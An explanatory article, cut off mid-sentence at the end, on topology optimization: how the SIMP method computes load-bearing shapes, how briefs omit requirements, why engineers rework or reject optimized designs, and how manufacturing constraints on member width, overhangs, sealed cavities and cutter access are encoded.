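# Why engineers reject optimized designs, and what this shows about incomplete objectives

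## How does a computer design a part, and what must it be told?

Topology optimization computes where to place material in a given space so that a part best meets a stated goal under stated limits. Engineers apply it to load-carrying parts such as brackets and suspension levers, usually to get the greatest stiffness from a given weight. "Topology" means how a part's members connect and how many holes lie between them. Older techniques adjust the outline or thicknesses of a layout that a person has drawn, while topology optimization starts from a plain block and produces the layout as well. The resulting shapes tend to look grown, with curved struts of uneven width, and engineers often decline to build them without changes. Many of their reasons concern what the computation included or left out.

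The field in its present form goes back to a 1988 paper by Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi, who treated a part as a porous material whose microscopic holes vary from place to place. Bendsøe (1989), in *Optimal shape design as a material distribution problem*, tried a cruder scheme that tracks only the material's density at each point. Researchers later named it SIMP, for Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization. Allaire, Cavallina and colleagues, in *The Homogenization Method for Topology Optimization of Structures*, call SIMP an over-simplified version of the porous-material approach. It nevertheless became the more popular method.

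*A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab* (Sigmund, 2001) presents a working SIMP program for students. One of its test problems is a short cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, which could serve as a wall bracket. The wall holds the left edge of a rectangle, a load pulls down on the lower right corner, and material may fill 40% of the rectangle.

### What the engineer enters

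The brief is the full set of inputs: the space available, the supports, the loads, the material, the limits and the goal. Sigmund's bracket needs very little input, but a working engineer has to enter more. In *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, Ryan McClelland explains what to enter for colleagues at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who use the commercial program Fusion 360.

| Input | Sigmund's bracket | McClelland's guide |
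|---|---|---|
| Design space | A rectangle of 32 by 20 squares | Solid regions to keep and regions to leave empty |
| Supports | The whole left edge | Bolt holes, fixed in every direction |
| Loads | One unit force, downward, at the lower right corner | Launch acceleration of each mounted component along three axes; separate cases for forces such as an astronaut's kick |
| Material | One elastic material | Several candidates, run side by side |
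| Material limit | 40% of the rectangle | A mass target, at first about 20% of the mass the part will carry |
| Goal | Greatest stiffness | Usually greatest stiffness, with a safety factor of 2 to 3 |

The design space takes the most thought. Fusion 360 calls the regions to keep "preserves" and the regions to leave empty "obstacles", and a single bolt needs both. The preserve is a collar of metal around the bolt, for the bolt to clamp. The obstacle has to fill the bolt hole, or the software will probably close the hole. McClelland also makes the obstacle 0.14 inch wider than the washer, to leave room for the milling cutter and for positioning errors. He makes it at least twice as long as the bolt, so that someone can insert the bolt. NASA's *Generative Design* page adds that a designer may also have to leave space for the path of a laser beam and for technicians' hands during assembly.

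Sigmund's program handles this more simply. If a pipe has to pass through the bracket, the user adds ten lines of code that mark a circle of squares as permanently empty. Without those lines, nothing in the program represents the pipe.

Language-model agents have begun to do some of this data entry. *Consequence-Guided Clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) lists several, including one that requires the user to confirm a picture of the loads and supports before it solves anything.

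### From a grey block to a bracket

Finite element analysis predicts how a part deforms by dividing it into elements, pieces simple enough to calculate. Each square in the bracket is one element, and neighbouring elements share corner points called nodes. The 693 nodes can each move horizontally and vertically, which gives 1,386 possible movements, but the wall prevents the 42 on the left edge. Each element has a stiffness matrix, a small table of numbers that relates the forces at its four corners to the movements of those corners. The program adds these tables into one large matrix K, writes the loads as a list F, and solves KU = F for the list of movements U. The equation means that the material's resistance balances the load at each node. Smaller elements give more accurate results but take longer to compute. McClelland warns that the mesh of elements used in the optimization run is too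 coarse to show local stress peaks near bolts, so engineers have to analyse the finished shape again on a finer mesh.

The optimizer also needs a single number to minimize. This is compliance, the work the loads do as the part deforms, and lower compliance means a stiffer part. For one unit force, it equals the distance the loaded corner sinks. (*SOPTX* (2025), a description of a recent software framework, points out that the usual formula strictly gives twice the energy stored in the part. The factor of two doesn't change which design is best.) If a part has several load cases (sets of forces and supports), Sigmund's program adds up their compliances.

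One could now treat each square as either solid or empty and search for the best combination, but 640 squares allow far too many combinations to try. SIMP therefore gives each element e a density xₑ anywhere between almost zero and one. The problem becomes:

minimize c(x) = UᵀKU = Σ xₑᵖ uₑᵀk₀uₑ

subject to KU = F, V(x)/V₀ = f, and 0 < x_min ≤ xₑ ≤ 1

Here c is compliance, uₑ contains the corner movements of element e, k₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element, V(x)/V₀ is the share of the design space that the material fills, and f is the permitted share, 0.4 for the bracket. The lower limit x_min is just above zero because an empty element would make the equations unsolvable.

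The exponent p penalizes intermediate densities. Nobody can order half-dense steel, so the final design should contain only solid and void. With the usual value p = 3, an element at half density has 0.5³ = 0.125 of the stiffness of a solid one. Spreading the material of one solid element over two therefore leaves the pair with a quarter of the original stiffness. Intermediate densities, in Bendsøe's words, give "very little stiffness at an unreasonable cost". With p = 1, half the material would give half the stiffness, and nothing would push the optimizer to remove intermediate densities.

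The run starts with every element at density 0.4, an even grey. After each finite element solution the program computes a sensitivity for every element, the rate at which compliance changes as that element's density rises. Since the loads stay the same while the material changes, differentiating the equilibrium equation gives

∂c/∂xₑ = −p xₑᵖ⁻¹ uₑᵀk₀uₑ

The minus sign means that extra material never makes the bracket less stiff. How much it helps depends on the element's current density and on uₑᵀk₀uₑ, which measures how strongly the load strains the element. A single finite element solution gives all 640 sensitivities, so the program doesn't have to test each element separately.

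A filter then replaces each sensitivity with a weighted average over nearby elements, because the raw values lead to designs that change with the size of the mesh. In the bracket, the filter reaches 1.2 element widths, so the only neighbors it includes are the four squares that share an edge with the element.

The update then moves material to where it helps most. The program divides each element's benefit per unit of material by a common value, λ, and multiplies the element's density by the square root of the result. An element whose benefit is four times λ would double in density, and one whose benefit is a quarter of λ would halve, but the program limits each step to keep the changes small. It finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval until the total volume comes to 40%. It then solves the equilibrium equation for the new densities and repeats the update, stopping when no density changes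 by more than 1%, a criterion Sigmund calls "sloppy".

At moderately low volumes, the remaining material forms a layout much like a truss. A last step rounds any leftover grey to solid or void. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026), a paper on generating such structures with a neural network, still presents this scheme, SIMP, as its framework.

### Many runs and a human choice

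Generative design is software that produces many candidate designs from stated goals and limits for a person to choose from. The term is partly commercial. Wong (2021) observes in *Optimize or Generate?* that it has replaced "topology optimization" as the phrase with market appeal. The two share much of their mathematics, but in practice they differ in how much one study covers.

Vlah, Žavbi and Vukašinović (2020), in *Evaluation of Topology Optimization and Generative Design Tools*, tested both methods on the same part, a small aluminium lever from a race car's suspension. Topology optimization took under two minutes and returned one shape, which the researchers then redrew by hand and checked for stress. The redrawn part was 45% lighter than the original. The generative study took two and a half hours and returned many designs, covering four materials and three manufacturing processes,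 plus an option with no manufacturing limits. Only a few combined a good shape with a suitable process and could go to production without further editing.

Of these processes, additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, has done the most to make these shapes practical, because it builds a part layer by layer and can produce branching forms that a cutting tool could not reach. But speakers at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploiting Advanced Manufacturing Capabilities* (2022) explained that the best design depends on the build direction and layer height, and that temporary supports under overhanging sections add cost and time. One team there had included such conditions when optimizing a bracket for NASA's Parker Solar Probe, and printed it without supports at less than half the mass of the conventional design. McClelland still recommends milling for most Goddard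 parts, because a milled part in a familiar material is the easiest and cheapest to qualify for flight.

The best-known example of engineers choosing among computer-generated designs comes from a trial by General Motors and Autodesk, the maker of Fusion 360. According to Autodesk, the software produced more than 150 valid designs for a seat-belt bracket. The engineers chose one that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original and combined eight components into a single 3D-printed part.

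In a smaller project, described in *Generative Design for Performance Enhancement, Weight Reduction, and its Industrial Implications*, Aman (2020) designed a lifting bracket as an engineering undergraduate, with about a dozen load cases, six materials and several manufacturing processes. Of the four designs in the final comparison, the stainless steel and cast iron versions weighed 1.42 and 1.28 pounds, and the two aluminium ones weighed 0.50 and 0.48. Aman chose the lightest, which ordinary three-axis milling could produce cheaply, even though the other aluminium design had a lower peak stress. Aman then edited the design by hand, trimming spare metal near the wall, thickening a highly stressed spot, and extending the mount so that the machine would handle properly. The brief had included no requirement for that last change.

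Such reworking is normal. In *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers, who all described a loop: they define the inputs, generate designs, evaluate them, and change the inputs. At the end, they select a result and refine it by hand. Some of what designers want, such as good looks, is hard to enter as a number.

### What the brief leaves out

Suppose Sigmund's bracket will hold a pump on the wall of a plant room. The stated objective is the goal and limits written in the brief, here the least compliance under one downward force, with the left edge fixed and 40% of the rectangle filled. The intended objective is everything the people concerned want from the bracket, written down or not. They want it to hold the pump stiffly, but also to let them clip a cable to its upper right corner and get a wrench onto the wall bolts. Clipping the cable and reaching the bolts are unstated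 requirements, parts of the intended objective missing from the brief.

The two objectives can differ even over loads and supports, which every brief contains. Yang and Wang collected 36 published problems whose descriptions left a detail of the loads or supports open, such as the exact height of a load. They listed the plausible readings of each problem and optimized a design for every reading. In 26 of the 36 problems, the design for the most obvious reading was more than 5% worse than the best available design under at least one other reading. An optimizer can converge on any of the readings, so convergence is poor evidence that the brief matched what its author meant. The test also makes briefs look somewhat more complete than they are, since it covers only the readings the two researchers listed and leaves out manufacturing.

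Omitting a requirement is worse than stating it vaguely, because the algorithm removes any material that isn't needed to meet the brief. The upper right corner of the bracket lies away from the path between the load and the wall, so the force hardly strains it. Its sensitivity is close to zero, and successive updates thin it until it is gone, because the same metal improves the score more elsewhere. If the goal is the least mass instead of the greatest stiffness, the material leaves the part altogether, and the cutting continues until the design reaches a stated limit such as the safety factor. Bendsøe wrote in 1989 that the method treats a structural element as "defined only by the loads it is supposed to carry", together with its volume and any stated limits on stress and strain. The algorithm can also add material where it shouldn't. If the brief omits the space needed for the wrench,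 that space stays empty only by chance, and a strut may grow through it.

McClelland's guide shows how literally the software follows its brief. Even when the brief includes a mounting point and its load, the software can leave that point disconnected from the rest of the part if the load is much smaller than the others, as with a half-kilogram component next to a ten-kilogram one. Stick-on heaters need a flat or cylindrical surface, which an optimized part may not have unless someone reserves one in advance or adds it afterwards. Assembly and testing sometimes reveal a need for unplanned mounting holes, for a cable or a thermal blanket, so McClelland advises engineers to add some spare ones to the finished design.

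## What do engineers say when they turn such designs down?

Engineers who dislike a computed design can refuse it outright, but published accounts more often describe them modifying it or using it as inspiration. Some keep most of the layout and change what bothers them, as McClelland does by adding spare holes. Others study where the software put the material and then draw a new part themselves.

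Nobody appears to have measured how often engineers reject optimized designs. Researchers have mostly spoken to small groups of people who already use optimization software or are interested in it, so an engineer who tried it once and gave up would probably not have taken part. The researchers also asked about design work in general, not about particular rejected parts. Their studies are more useful for learning what reasons people give than for estimating how often they reject designs.

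### Parts that look wrong or look weak

In *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process*, Saadi and Yang (2023) followed up their work on the design loop by describing how six regular users get what they want from generative tools. Two worked in mechanical engineering, two in industrial design and two in architecture. Their products ranged from small brackets and car components to furniture and large building structures. Three had used their software for more than three years, and one for a few months.

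Although the programs mostly take quantities as inputs, all six designers also considered appearance. They adjusted the inputs until the software returned a shape they liked, or they edited the result by hand. One designer cut a generated part in half, mirrored it to make it symmetrical, and fed it back into the program as a starting shape to exaggerate its features.

Appearance can also affect whether people believe a part is strong. One designer recalled often wanting "something that looks robust", and making a piece fatter and squarer so that it would seem more resistant even when it wasn't. The extra metal is waste under the stated objective, but it may be what makes the part acceptable to a client who will never see the stress analysis.

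A requirement about looks can easily be left out of the brief. One interviewee said that nobody talks about looks in design reviews of mechanical parts, but clients and installers react to them once they see the finished product on site. Looks matter much less if a cover will hide the part, according to another comment about a "visually noisy" design.

The more experienced users also treated results as inspiration. One said that even a designer who discards the final geometry learns what an optimized version would look like and can use that as "the jumping off point to create something manually". Another said experts know in advance when a shape that looks great on screen will turn out to be "super fragile" in a test.

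The designer's judgement therefore affects the outcome even when everyone starts from the same brief. Saadi and Yang point to a 2013 contest in which GE set the goals and limits for a jet-engine bracket and received more than 700 different designs, many of them made with optimization software. They add that personal taste can also make a part worse. They interviewed six people, all willing users, so they could establish that these practices exist but not how common they are.

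### Requirements left until after the run

Endress, Rieser and Zimmermann (2023), in *On the Treatment of Requirements in DfAM* (design for additive manufacturing), worked from requirement lists instead of opinions. They recorded how designers had dealt with each requirement for three metal parts developed with industrial partners. One was a gripper that holds screws for an automatic screwdriver and may have to last more than a million cycles, and another was a bracket for an aircraft engine. Both went through topology optimization. The third was a probe for the exhaust of a gas turbine, with internal channels leading from fifty measuring openings. Engineers redesigned its interior by hand.

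The three lists contain 33 requirements. The designers included 12 directly in the problem they set out to solve, including mass, stiffness and available space, and six indirectly. For the engine bracket, they kept some regions empty so that a machinist could clamp the printed part and reach it with a tool. For the gripper, they treated low mass as a partial stand-in for low cost.

The designers left the other 15 requirements out of the optimization problem. They dealt with them by choosing a suitable material or process, or checked them once the shape was final. These included surface roughness, hardness, dimensional accuracy and resistance to creep, the slow deformation of hot metal under load. Peak stress was among them for the gripper and the bracket, because stress limits are still difficult to include reliably in topology optimization. Endress and colleagues round the shares to about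 40%, 20% and 40%, and do not claim that other projects would show the same split.

Someone had written down all 33 requirements, so a requirement can be missing from the brief even when everyone on the project knows about it. An optimizer can finish with nearly half the list unchecked. Engineers could then reject the design for failing one of those requirements, but the study has no such cases because the researchers included only completed projects. The designers did make small changes to the optimized gripper so that it would print without temporary supports, and it was still 30% lighter than the conventional one at the same stiffness.

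### Making and inspecting the part

Participants in the closing discussions of the National Academies workshop repeatedly complained about production. Haydn Wadley of the University of Virginia said it was still not possible to go from an optimized design to a manufactured product. That is too strong as a general claim, since one team at the workshop had already printed its optimized bracket for the Parker Solar Probe, but others described similar trouble. Joseph DeSimone of the 3D-printing company Carbon called manufacturability a key constraint, and Ryan Watkins said NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had struggled to get additive manufacturing into its flight designs.

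Wadley and William King of the University of Illinois were also concerned about quality control. Some optimized parts have thousands of geometric features, far more than existing tools can measure, and Wadley and King asked whether a manufacturer could do without inspecting them. Christopher Spadaccini of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said the methods for examining a part without damaging it were slow, expensive and geometrically inaccurate. Dianne Chong, who had retired from Boeing, thought the problem was more manageable because not every detail of a large part is critical. She wanted designers and structural analysts involved throughout so that people would have confidence in the design.

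Data from the printing process could help investigators find the cause of a later failure. But Spadaccini says that many production partners prefer not to keep it, because they fear being held liable.

William Benard of the Army Research Laboratory objected that real equipment has to cope with many physical conditions at once, and that optimizing for only one or two creates new and unexpected failure modes. He suggested building automated workflows that would cover every relevant factor for a product such as a ground vehicle, including temperature range and chemical exposure, although setting one up could be expensive.

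Some of the resistance may have less to do with the parts themselves. Jennifer Wolk of the Office of Naval Research blamed a culture that holds additive manufacturing to the constraints of conventional methods because people don't realistically understand what optimized designs offer. Reinhard Radermacher of the University of Maryland found that companies were very cost-conscious but more open to new ideas once they could see a performance benefit.

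These remarks come from a discussion and are not backed by data. But many of the speakers develop or use the technology themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

### Explanation, checking and sign-off

An engineer may be unwilling to approve a design even without a specific fault to point to. Vincalek, Walton and Evans (2020), in *It's the Journey Not the Destination*, surveyed 23 people about genetic algorithms. These optimizers generate a population of designs, score them, and combine and alter the best ones to produce the next generation. Like SIMP, they depend on a score that somebody has defined, though they search differently.

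The researchers recruited respondents through social media and email. Nine respondents were students, eight described themselves as design engineers, and seven had a professional connection to one of the researchers. Of the eighteen people who said whether they trusted designs produced by automated optimization, thirteen expressed some doubt and three trusted the designs outright. The doubters wanted to check results by hand or test them in the real world. One design engineer said that parts of the process require experience and intuition, and a student mentioned cost, manufacturing and whether people could use the product.

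Doubt did not usually mean rejection. Twelve of the 18 people who answered another question thought an algorithm could help their own design process, and so did 69% of the doubters. (The paper's discussion gives the overall share as 76% instead of 67%.)

Vincalek and colleagues conclude that algorithms win engineers' trust more by explaining how they reach a result than by producing good results. Their evidence for that ranking is thin. One manager in the survey described winning over new colleagues through the outcome of a project, which suggests that results count too. They also cite a larger 2017 survey showing that architects want explanations. Of the 165 respondents, 93% wanted to understand the principles behind an algorithm, while 54% wanted full control over the process.

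One respondent asked who would be liable if a design made by an algorithm caused a death. Somebody still has to take responsibility for the part, however well it performs.

Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) looked at responsibility in more detail in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*. They conducted 33 interviews at 28 companies: six large enterprises, 14 small or medium ones, five AI developers and three makers of engineering software. They deliberately included sceptical organizations and cases where a company had not adopted AI. They studied AI in engineering generally, especially agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, so the interviews reveal more about how engineers approve a machine's work than about optimized shapes.

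The interviewees insisted on a human check in safety-critical and regulated work. Engineers at large aerospace companies use AI to generate candidate solutions, which people then validate. How much checking engineers want depends on the consequences of an error. For example, an engineer at Cyvl, a road-inspection company, was relaxed about software misjudging the severity of a pothole, because the repair takes similar effort either way.

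For more serious decisions, interviewees wanted to test a system against cases with known answers, know how accurate it was, and trace any failure to its cause. An engineer at a defence robotics company said that the team can find the line of code responsible for a failure in conventional software, but that finding the cause is much harder with a black-box model. Several interviewees wanted a log of every action the AI takes and a record of exactly what it changed, since an engineer may have to defend the work to a regulator, an insurer or a court.

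Most of this fits into engineers' existing procedures. NASA projects pass through a preliminary design review, a critical design review and a test readiness review, in which specialists examine the work before it moves to the next stage. A NASA engineer saw no reason to abandon these reviews for AI-generated work, but thought faster design might call for more frequent human reviews and some automated ones. A manager at a large defence contractor said the company applies the same checkpoints to AI decisions as to human ones and approves whatever passes. Under that rule, nobody can refuse a design merely because a computer produced it.

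The complaints about unpredictable AI apply only partly to topology optimization. Language models can give different answers to the same question, but Sigmund's program always returns the same bracket from the same inputs. An engineer can rerun it and check the arithmetic. Neither step shows whether the brief was complete, and a reviewer may know of requirements that experts have never written down. Edwards and colleagues also found such unwritten requirements. Their sample was not random, and they did not try to estimate how common any of these attitudes are.

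### Can a score capture what matters?

Daniel Davis (2020), a former director of research at the office company WeWork, argued in an essay on generative design in architecture that it was "doomed to fail".

Davis argues that the software produces hundreds of options because it cannot distinguish good ideas from bad ones. Comparing hundreds of buildings properly is hard work, so the designer filters them by score, and a score can include only what somebody knows how to calculate. To illustrate this, he built a program that generates draft emails and lets the user filter them by length. Words are easy to count, but nobody had a comparable measure of persuasiveness or wit.

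He sees the same difficulty in architecture. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers scored floor plans by the walking time between rooms, which was easy to calculate but not particularly important. Later tools scored sunlight or views, which are only part of what makes a building good. The designer must either optimize for "the calculable rather than the important" or ignore the scores and look through every design.

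Davis titled this part of the essay "What you can measure isn't what matters". The six designers' experience supports a weaker claim, that some of what matters is hard to measure. Bill Allen, whose firm carries out generative studies for architects, disputed Davis's stronger claim in EvolveLAB's *Is Generative Design Doomed to Fail?* He asked about cases where what matters can be measured, such as a hospital that wants nurses to reach patients quickly. Davis had dismissed almost the same measure. Walking distance may matter far more on a ward than in a house, so its value as a proxy depends on who will use the building. Allen granted that software can hardly account for every goal of every client. He recommended using generative design for narrow targets and leaving people free to override the result.

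Mechanical engineers replied in the comments under the essay. Chris Wilkes wrote that his field often uses generative design, with software that narrows the options by criteria such as the manufacturing method. Davis accepted that generative design could work where the constraints are known, performance is easy to define, and one algorithm applies to many similar problems.

A bracket seems to meet those conditions, since its loads are usually known and its stiffness and mass are easy to calculate. But the requirement lists that Endress and colleagues compiled suggest that a part with a clear goal can still have many requirements left out of the problem given to the optimizer, so the concession applies better to the goal than to the whole brief.

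In May 2023, after ChatGPT and image generators had become popular, Davis added an epilogue withdrawing his prediction that generative design would fail. He explained that the newer tools come with a general-purpose model and return one answer or a few, while Autodesk's approach had required designers to build a model for each project and sort through the results. He still doubted that anyone could build an equivalent for architecture, because too few building models existed to train it on. He did not revisit his claim about measurement. By then he also used "generative design" to mean something different, so his retraction has little bearing on software that optimizes a part against a numerical goal.

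Peter Bentley, a computer scientist with three decades in the field and a visiting professor at Autodesk, reached a similar view of scores from his own projects. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) criticized researchers who report their system's scores but never look at what it produced. He warned that the design with the best score is quite often "nothing more than a cheat" that exploits a loophole in the metric, the algorithm or the way the program represents a shape. A design that scores terribly, on the other hand, sometimes contains a brilliant idea. Designers may not know they want such a design until they see it, in which case they could not have specified it in advance.

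### When the software costs more work than it saves

A computer can generate a shape in hours at most, but the surrounding work can take a person much longer. Saadi and Yang observe that some problems have too many objectives, or too many unquantified qualities, for the software to represent accurately. Designers then spend time reformulating the problem and repairing the results, which may cancel out the time saved. A finished part may also be hard to adapt to a later product with slightly different specifications, whereas designers traditionally make parts modular for that purpose.

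Davis argued that revisions make this worse, because every change in a project forces the designer either to start the process again or to continue by hand. The interviews suggest the opposite for early design work. One designer said that once the setup exists, they can get a new geometry by pushing a button when the requirements change. Both accounts can be right if they describe different stages of a project. Rerunning the software takes little work while the brief is still changing, but much more once someone has edited the result by hand, since a new run will not include those edits.

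Choosing among the results also takes work. Bentley once offered the artist Gordana Novakovic a program for evolving the shapes of blood and immune cells for an artwork. When she realized she might have to look through hundreds or thousands of options, she decided to make the cells out of clay instead. Bentley concluded that designers need a few viable options, or better still, a few controls that change a design in useful ways.

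### Refusals and their reasons

The clearest refusals in these accounts are of software rather than finished parts. Novakovic chose clay before she had seen any options. David Byram, a design engineer who commented on the essay by Davis, dismissed generative design as soon as he saw Autodesk promote it, because a design in real manufacturing can go in too many directions. An engineer at a robotics start-up told Edwards and colleagues that they avoided AI coding assistants because they usually had to rewrite the code. Two people in the survey by Vincalek and colleagues also gave job security as a reason not to want more automation.

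When a design does exist, people mostly report correcting it, checking it or learning from it. A commenter named Betsy described the usual practice in aerospace, where engineers use generative design on weight-critical parts to find where they can remove material. They then run more accurate analyses in other programs and test the part physically. Betsy wrote that the software's output isn't usually the final result.

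| Reason | What people reported | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| The factory cannot make it | Speakers at the National Academies workshop called manufacturability a key constraint; the gripper studied by Endress and colleagues would have needed temporary supports | Rework: the designers adjusted the gripper's shape |
| It fails outside the stated loads | Benard warned of new failure modes; an interviewee of Saadi and Yang described shapes that look good on screen and prove fragile | Further analysis and physical tests |
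| Nobody can inspect or maintain it | Some parts have more features than existing tools can measure | Calls for better inspection methods; no account of a specific refusal |
| It looks or feels wrong | All six designers interviewed by Saadi and Yang considered appearance, and one wanted parts to look robust | Rework: they changed the inputs or edited the shape |
| Nobody can explain it or sign it off | 13 of 18 people doubted automated designs in the survey by Vincalek and colleagues; companies told Edwards and colleagues that a human check was essential | Checks by hand, tests and formal reviews; AI limited to suggestions |
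| It costs more effort than it saves | Reformulating, comparing and repairing designs can use up the time saved | Manual work, sometimes with the result as inspiration; some people refuse the tool |

No engineer in these accounts describes a specific optimized part and explains why it was rejected and what replaced it. Companies have little incentive to publish designs they abandoned, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such refusals are rare. Maintenance is the least documented reason. Nobody reported changing or rejecting a part because it would be hard to service, but the researchers do not mention interviewing maintenance technicians, who would probably be the first to notice the problem.

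## Why are optimized shapes often hard to make?

Manufacturing objections are probably the easiest to express mathematically, because they come from the physical limits of machines. A milling cutter has a fixed length and diameter, and a mould has to open, but a standard optimizer accounts for neither fact. Yamada and Noguchi (2021), in *Topology optimization with a closed cavity exclusion constraint for additive manufacturing*, attribute this to how the method scores shapes. Every score comes from a physical simulation, for example of how far the part bends, and that simulation does not measure whether a factory can make the part. Researchers have therefore had to invent a measure for each obstacle.

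Engineers could instead repair the shape after the optimizer finishes. Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi (2019), in *Exploring Feasible Design Spaces for Heterogeneous Constraints*, warn that such repairs may sacrifice the performance gained by optimization. Their example is a car bonnet latch that must turn about 20 degrees without leaving the space reserved for it. This constraint involves movement rather than manufacture, but the difficulty is the same. The researchers generated a range of latches with different trade-offs between weight and stiffness, and none stayed within the space. Trimming an optimized latch to fit changed its load paths, so it missed its stiffness target. They succeeded by first computing a shape that stays inside the space as it turns, and then letting the optimizer remove material from it, which cannot make the latch stick out.

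### Members that are too thin

Printers and mills cannot produce members below a certain width. Manufacturing errors can also make a whole part slightly thinner or thicker than the drawing. *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization* (Sigmund, 2009) shows this in a tiny light-guiding device. The electron beam that cut the pattern was out of focus, so every hole came out too large and the fine details merged. The device was useless, and nobody tested it. Worn milling tools can cause similar errors in larger parts.

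Sigmund's remedy was to optimize several versions of the part together: the nominal version, which is the one to be made, an eroded version that is thinner all over, and a dilated version that is thicker all over. Trillet, Duysinx and Fernández (2021), in *Note on the minimum length scale and its defining parameters*, describe a later form of the method, which starts by averaging the densities of nearby elements:

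x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = max(0, 1 − dᵢⱼ/R)

Here xⱼ is the density of element j, dᵢⱼ is its distance from element i, and R is the filter radius. (The formula assumes elements of equal size.) A second step, called projection, compares each average with a threshold. Elements above the threshold become solid and the rest become void. In practice the program uses a smooth curve instead of a sharp step, because the optimizer needs derivatives. A high threshold gives the eroded version, a middle one the nominal version and a low one the dilated version. The optimizer then works on whichever version performs worst:

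minimize max(c(eroded), c(nominal), c(dilated))

This also sets a minimum width. Trillet and colleagues calculate the average along a line that crosses a solid strip of width h, and find that it is h/R − h²/4R² at the middle of the strip. Suppose R is 4 millimetres, the nominal threshold is 0.5 and the eroded threshold is 0.75. For a 4-millimetre strip, the average is 0.75 at the middle and 0.5 at each edge, so the strip keeps its full width in the nominal version and shrinks to a line in the eroded one. For a 3-millimetre strip, the average at the middle is only 0.61, so the strip appears in the nominal version but not in the eroded one. If the strip carries a load, the resulting gap makes the eroded part's compliance rise sharply, and the optimizer has to thicken the strip or remove it.

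The thinnest member is therefore 4 millimetres wide. With the nominal threshold at 0.5 and an eroded threshold η between 0.5 and 0.75, the general formula is

minimum width = 2R√(η − 0.5)

An engineer whose printer needs walls of at least 2 millimetres could keep the same thresholds and set R to 2 millimetres.

The dilated version should protect narrow gaps in the same way, since a gap that closes changes the part. But Sigmund points out that when the goal is stiffness, the eroded version always performs worst because it has the least material. The other two versions then have no effect on the result. Trillet and colleagues make the dilated version affect the result again by applying the material limit to it. The method still controls widths only if all the versions have the same layout of members and holes, which *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints* describes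 as not guaranteed.

Designing a beam to tolerate manufacturing errors can reduce its stiffness only slightly. Sigmund optimized a standard test beam on a mesh of 240 by 80 elements, with half the space filled. Doubling the filter radius raised the compliance of the nominal beam from 190.7 to 192.8, and doubling it again raised it to 196.2, a total increase of 2.9%. The beam with the smallest radius already had some allowance for error, so this isn't a comparison with an unprotected beam. Manufacturing errors can still make a protected beam less stiff. At the largest radius, the eroded beam has a compliance of 274.2, about 40% more than the nominal one, but it still holds together.

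Sigmund ran into trouble when he first tried a harder problem, a force inverter, which is a flexible one-piece mechanism that turns a push into a pull. Ordinary optimization gives it hinges so thin that slight erosion would cut the mechanism apart. Optimizing the eroded, nominal and dilated versions together removed those hinges, but patches of grey, half-dense material appeared in the nominal design. The nominal version performed better than the other two, so the optimizer could add useless material to it without penalty, and that material stiffened the dilated version. In Sigmund's words, the optimizer had "taken advantage of a flaw in the problem formulation". Later researchers fixed this by passing the nominal version through the same filter and threshold as the others.

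### Overhangs that need supports

A 3D printer cannot easily start a surface in empty space without temporary supports, and these may be hard to machine off if they are deep inside the part. A common rule is that a sloping underside can support itself if it rises at 45 degrees or more.

Engineers can encode the rule by limiting the slope of every surface. *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation* (2022) tests such a limit and reports that it tends to produce triangles that point downwards. Both sides of each triangle are steep enough, but nothing supports the tip. The limit therefore makes designs easier to print but doesn't guarantee that they support themselves. *Reducing computational effort in topology optimization considering the deformation in additive manufacturing* (2024) adds a second limit, against shapes that bulge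 downwards.

A filter can instead imitate the printing process. *Graph Neural Network-Based Topology Optimization for Self-Supporting Structures in Additive Manufacturing* (2025) credits Langelaar with a filter that works through the part layer by layer. In two dimensions, no element can be denser than the densest of three elements in the layer below, the one directly beneath it and the ones to that element's left and right. The tip of a hanging triangle has only void beneath it, so the filter removes the tip, then each layer above it in turn, until the triangle is gone.

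Self-supporting parts need not be much less stiff. *Self-supporting Topology Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2017) reports compliance very close to that of unconstrained designs across many two- and three-dimensional tests. *Customized topology optimization for additive manufacturing* describes a way to reduce printing time directly, by penalizing the outlines that the printer traces in each layer. Parts printed substantially faster but lost some stiffness.

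### Cavities that trap powder

The most popular metal printing process spreads thin layers of powder and melts the required pattern into each with a laser. Afterwards someone has to remove the loose powder, which is impossible if it is in a sealed cavity. Adding a small hole later to let the powder out takes extra work and reduces the part's performance.

Yamada and Noguchi detect sealed cavities by simulating an imaginary flow of heat. Every empty region produces heat, solid material insulates, and the outer boundary is held at a temperature of zero. An empty region with an opening to the outside loses its heat and stays near zero, while a sealed cavity warms up to one. The program adds up the temperatures over the whole design space and requires the total to be zero. Because this is an ordinary physics calculation, the optimizer can work out how each change in shape would affect the total.

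The constraint was tested on a two-metre block with a load on top and supports at both ends of its base. The ordinary design got its stiffness from plates and contained a sealed cavity. The constrained design used columns, and all its empty spaces were open to the outside. Compliance, which is lower in stiffer designs, rose by about 0.1%, from 0.13597 to 0.13611. It rose by less than 0.2% in two further pairs of runs with different smoothing.

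The constraint barely reduced stiffness but changed the whole layout, and an engineer would not have arrived at the columns just by drilling holes in the plates. In a second problem, about conducting heat, the constrained and unconstrained shapes were nearly identical except for one small hole. Yamada and Noguchi recommend always including the constraint, since nobody can tell beforehand how much it will change the shape. They also printed a steel model of a constrained design at one-twentieth scale, without altering the shape.

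An opening can still be too narrow for the powder to escape, so *Lattice Structure Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) counts a cavity as open only if a wide enough channel leads out of it. A lattice repeats one small cell many times, and a cavity that is open in a single cell may become sealed once neighbouring cells surround it. The method therefore checks a block of cells together.

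### Surfaces that no cutter can reach

Printing does not suit every part. Many industrial parts need a precision and surface quality that only machining can provide, according to Mirzendehdel, Behandish and Nelaturi (2020), in *Topology Optimization with Accessibility Constraint for Multi-Axis Machining*. A milling machine has to remove all the metal between the original block and the finished shape. For each point p in the block, the researchers compute

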